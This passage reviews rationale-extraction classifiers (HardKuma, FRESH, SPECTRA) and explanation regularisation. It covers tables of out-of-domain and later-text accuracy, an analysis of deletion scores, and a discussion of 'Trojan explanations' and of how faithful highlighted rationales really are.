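The second term rewards keeping neighbouring words, and $B$ limits the length. Suppose that three words score 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, that $B = 1$, and that there is no reward for neighbours. The best mask is then (0.85, 0.15, 0), which splits the one-word budget between the first two words.

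### Accuracy on reviews from other sources

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested HardKuma and FRESH on the same twelve out-of-domain pairs they used for their deletion scores. They built HardKuma from LSTMs because a BERT version did no better, and compared it with an LSTM that read the full text. They built FRESH from BERT and compared it with a full-text BERT classifier. The table gives macro F1 averaged over five runs, and the FRESH results use scaled attention. A dagger marks out-of-domain results that did not differ significantly from the full-text classifier's.

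| Trained on → tested on | LSTM, full text | HardKuma | Words HardKuma kept | BERT, full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST → SST** | 81.7 | 77.6 | 56.8% | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| SST → IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7† | 39.5% | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| SST → Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7† | 32.7% | 87.9 | 88.1† |
| **IMDB → IMDB** | 87.4 | 82.0 | 1.9% | 91.1 | 87.9 |
| IMDB → SST | 77.5 | 73.6 | 16.8% | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2† | 3.1% | 91.0 | 87.8 |
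| **Yelp → Yelp** | 96.0 | 92.4 | 7.4% | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 14.1% | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 4.7% | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| **Music → Music** | 67.6 | 66.8 | 18.4% | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| Music → Instruments | 54.2 | 53.3† | 25.8% | 61.2 | 58.0† |
| Music → Pantry | 55.3 | 54.7† | 27.8% | 64.6 | 59.1 |
| **Pantry → Pantry** | 67.9 | 66.6 | 18.9% | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| Pantry → Music | 50.9 | 51.0† | 11.2% | 59.5 | 57.7† |
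| Pantry → Instruments | 55.9 | 57.4† | 18.2% | 64.5 | 63.8† |
| **Instruments → Instruments** | 67.2 | 66.7 | 19.2% | 71.5 | 69.8 |
| Instruments → Music | 54.3 | 53.7† | 13.9% | 61.3 | 60.0† |
| Instruments → Pantry | 61.1 | 59.5† | 24.4% | 68.2 | 64.5 |

HardKuma showed no significant difference from its full-text counterpart in nine of the twelve out-of-domain pairs, and FRESH showed none in five. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that HardKuma can be used out of domain without much loss of accuracy, and that FRESH can too with a good attribution method.

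The count of nine makes HardKuma look better than it is. The LSTM is a much weaker standard than BERT, averaging an F1 of 63.0 over the twelve pairs against BERT's 75.3. On Yelp reviews, the LSTM trained on IMDB scored 41.0, which is worse than guessing between two equally common classes, so matching it means little. A difference can also be insignificant because the results are noisy. HardKuma's loss of 3.9 points when trained on IMDB and tested on SST was significant, but its larger loss of 6.2 points in the opposite direction was not, because its F1 had a standard deviation of 15.1 across runs. Despite its lower count, FRESH with scaled attention had a higher F1 than HardKuma in 11 of the twelve pairs.

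When trained on Yelp, both methods did worse than the full-text classifiers. HardKuma lost 8 points on SST and 11 on IMDB, and FRESH lost 27 on SST and 11 on IMDB. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that HardKuma learned more domain-specific information from Yelp's very large training set. But the full-text classifiers trained on the same reviews transferred well, so the size of the training set can't fully explain the losses.

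Another possible cause for FRESH is the length of the extracts, which the researchers set separately for each test collection, at 10% for Yelp, 20% for SST and 2% for IMDB. The predictor therefore trained on extracts of about 15 tokens but received only three or four from an SST sentence and about five from an IMDB review. On SST it was wrong about four times in ten, and its calibration error was 33.5 points. Most of that error must be overconfidence, since a two-class classifier is never less than 50% confident. A user would therefore often have seen a short rationale with a confident but wrong label.

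HardKuma sets the length of its own rationales, and that length depends partly on the training domain. On SST sentences, the classifier trained on SST kept 57% of the words, while the one trained on Yelp kept 14%. In some cases, a classifier kept a similar number of words across domains rather than a similar percentage. For example, the Yelp classifier kept about 11 words of a Yelp review and about 12 of an IMDB review, although IMDB reviews are much longer. The length of a rationale on text from outside the training domain is therefore poor evidence of how much of that text is relevant to the label.

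### Accuracy on later text

Zhao and colleagues added SPECTRA and tested all three models on their six datasets of older and newer texts. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost by using only a rationale. The first number is for texts from the training period and the second is for the newest texts. The baseline is an LSTM for HardKuma and SPECTRA, and BERT for FRESH.

| Dataset | HardKuma | SPECTRA | FRESH, scaled attention |
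|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.5 → 2.0 | 4.0 → 1.7 | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| X-FACT | 24.4 → 17.5 | 12.3 → 9.4 | 5.7 → 8.2 |
| FactCheck | 8.3 → 7.9 | 5.1 → 6.6 | −0.7 → −0.7 |
| Amazon music reviews | 0.6 → 2.3 | 23.4 → 15.4 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| Amazon pantry reviews | 3.9 → 4.3 | 18.5 → 15.5 | 7.4 → 10.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 19.7 → 23.2 | 6.3 → 8.5 | 3.8 → 2.5 |

The losses varied much less over time than between datasets. Zhao and colleagues describe the models as mostly robust, but recommend HardKuma and SPECTRA for later text only where they already match the full-text model on text from the training period. That condition excludes many of these cases. On X-FACT, HardKuma's F1 was about 10 with a standard deviation of zero over five runs, as if it always predicted the same class. A model that ignores its input would perform about as poorly on later text. On FactCheck, HardKuma kept 79% of the words,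 too many for the rationale to explain much.

SPECTRA's poor results may not be typical of the method. Zhao and colleagues report using a set of constraints called XorAtMostOne, which Guerreiro and Martins describe for matching words between two sentences rather than for highlighting words in one text.

### Deletion scores and FRESH accuracy

If a high deletion score means that a rationale contains what matters, FRESH should be more accurate when it uses attribution methods with high scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras checked this by ranking the five methods by FRESH's F1 and by each deletion score, for all 18 combinations of training and test collection. Only four of the 36 rank correlations were significant, three of them for sufficiency. For the Yelp classifier on SST, both scores correlated at −0.67 with F1. Scaled attention had the best deletion scores there and gave FRESH its worst F1,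 59.3, compared with 69.8 for plain attention.

The researchers conclude that deletion scores can't serve as early indicators of FRESH's performance. That is right in practice, but the two may still be related. With only five methods to rank, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 in magnitude to be significant, so even −0.67 is not. Of the 36 correlations, 33 were positive, with averages of 0.41 for sufficiency and 0.36 for comprehensiveness.

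Some of the correlations also depend on doubtful figures. For the pantry classifier on music reviews, FRESH's published F1 with integrated gradients is 57.7, with the same score and standard deviation reported for scaled attention. Input times gradient, a method closely related to integrated gradients, scored 41.2. The 57.7 looks like a copying error, and the published correlation of 0.05 with sufficiency depends on it. If integrated gradients had also scored about 41, the correlation would be 0.3 or 0.4.

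Even with clean data, the two measures could legitimately differ, because FRESH's F1 compares predictions with the correct labels, while sufficiency compares them with the original classifier's prediction. If that classifier mislabels a restaurant review because of one misleading word, a faithful rationale contains the word and may lead FRESH to the same mistake. Such mistakes would lower FRESH's F1 because the explanations are faithful. A low F1 therefore doesn't show that an attribution method is unfaithful, and the mismatch alone doesn't show that sufficiency is wrong.

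High accuracy doesn't prove faithfulness either. On music reviews from the training period, Zhao and colleagues found that DeepLift's sufficiency was only about half that of random words. Yet FRESH reached an F1 of 70.9 with DeepLift's rationales, slightly above BERT's 69.3 on the full reviews. As in their test with a second classifier, the predictor may have been better at classifying short extracts or used which words were selected as a clue.

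### How much "inherently faithful" guarantees

Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the extract. Chrysostomou and Aletras, and Zhao and colleagues, likewise call select-then-predict models inherently faithful. Unlike a deletion score, this guarantee doesn't weaken on unfamiliar text, but it covers only the predictor. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that one can't readily tell why FRESH selected a particular rationale, and that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses it. The extractor processes the whole text and is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

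Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that this gap can make a faithful rationale useless. An extractor could predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of highlights, for instance by highlighting the beginning of positive reviews and the end of negative ones, or commas for one class and full stops for the other. The predictor would still see only the highlighted words, but its prediction would not depend on their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call such rationales Trojan explanations.

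The rationale can also mislead when its words look reasonable. One published example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." An extractor could classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which would then also output "negative". The highlight would omit the word that determined the classification.

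To see whether codes occur in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict each model's label from only the pattern of kept and dropped positions. For HardKuma, the network scored 62.8% on SST, where guessing gets 50%, and 42.4% on AG News, where guessing gets 25%. For FRESH, it scored 52.2% and 35.4%. Guessing is a weak comparison because the pattern also reveals the length of the text, which may be related to the label.

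A second experiment, with a better baseline, predicted the label from length and from counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, first in the full text and then in the extract. On AG News, the score rose from 41.4% for full texts to 47.7% for HardKuma's extracts and 43.3% for FRESH's. These features therefore carried more information about the label in the extracts than in the full texts, though the difference was small for FRESH. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the results don't prove that the predictors use this information.

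Neither experiment tests whether the choice of ordinary words encodes the full-text classifier's answer, and a result from Zhao and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that it does. On FactCheck, FRESH's predictor reproduced almost all of the full-text classifier's predictions from 20% of the tokens. That classifier had an F1 of only 71 to 74, so the predictor must have copied most of its mistakes too. This could happen because the choice of words reveals the full-text classifier's answer, or because the same words misled both classifiers.

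Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose a model that predicts from the full text, then selects words as evidence for that prediction, and finally checks that those words alone lead to the same label. This loses no accuracy, and it presents the highlights as support for a decision already made. But the final check is close to a sufficiency test, so it has the same weakness on short fragments unless the classifier has trained on them.

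They also propose a stricter standard, "aligned faithfulness", under which an explanation must describe the model correctly and mean what its readers take it to mean. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) replies that this standard applies only to interpretations, because evidence such as a set of highlighted words has no meaning until someone interprets it. This distinction clears up part of the dispute. The design of HardKuma and FRESH guarantees that the predictor receives only the highlighted words, but not the interpretation that it predicts a label because of what those words mean.

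### Training on human highlights

Another approach lets the classifier read the whole text but trains it to rely on words that people consider relevant. Explanation regularization adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the classifier's attributions are from human highlights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier needs no highlights after training. Developers hope it will ignore accidental patterns in its training domain and therefore transfer better to other domains.

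In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on SST sentences and tested them on other kinds of reviews. Guiding the attention weights with a penalty on the mean absolute difference raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp, from 90.7% to 92.2% on Amazon products and from 89.8% to 96.2% on long film reviews. Accuracy on SST itself hardly changed. For sentence pairs, the best guided classifier raised macro F1 from 46.2 to 55.3 on a dataset it was not trained on.

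The guided classifiers also did better on film reviews that people had edited to change their meaning. They classified the original and every edited version correctly in 81% of cases, compared with 74% without guidance. But when the attributions came from a separately trained explainer, guidance often reduced accuracy, in one case to 74.7% on the long film reviews.

Human highlights on individual texts may not be necessary. When Joshi and colleagues instead marked every word in general lists of sentiment words, the gains on unfamiliar reviews were about as large as with human highlights. All these averages come from three training runs, and accuracy on long film reviews without guidance had a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

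Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated the sentiment experiment with 15 runs. The F1 gain from attention guidance shrank to 2.1 points on long film reviews and was 0.7 points on Yelp. Much of the gain came from avoiding runs that transferred badly.

They then asked whether the guided classifiers rely more on the highlighted words. Training rewards attention weights for matching human highlights, so a better match in those weights is weak evidence that they do. The researchers therefore looked at methods that played no part in training, such as DecompX, which covers all the layers. They measured how often a method ranks a highlighted word above one that is not highlighted, where chance is 50%. In strict training, the classifier had to match the highlights almost as closely as a model trained only to match them. Attention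 rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers, and the other attention method uses only the top layer.

| Guided method | Top-layer attention's match with human highlights (SST) | DecompX's match (SST) | F1, long film reviews | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 57.5% | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6% | 57.8% | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 87.6% | 56.8% | 90.6 | 94.5 |
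| Attention rollout, strict | 63.2% | 81.3% | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Input times gradient, strict | 63.9% | 64.8% | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Guiding the top layer made its attention weights far more human-like but left DecompX's attributions almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier satisfies the penalty in the top layer and keeps using other words in the layers below. The other attributions changed substantially only under strict guidance of methods that cover the whole network, and the classifiers trained this way were less accurate on every unfamiliar dataset. Across training runs, classifiers with more human-like attributions did not reliably perform better out of domain.

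The study used one pre-trained model and only sentiment data, and its evidence about reliance comes from attribution methods that may be unfaithful. Still, top-layer guidance changed little according to several methods that work in different ways. Such training could make the attention highlights more misleading to someone who sees only them, because they become more convincing without describing the classifier any better.
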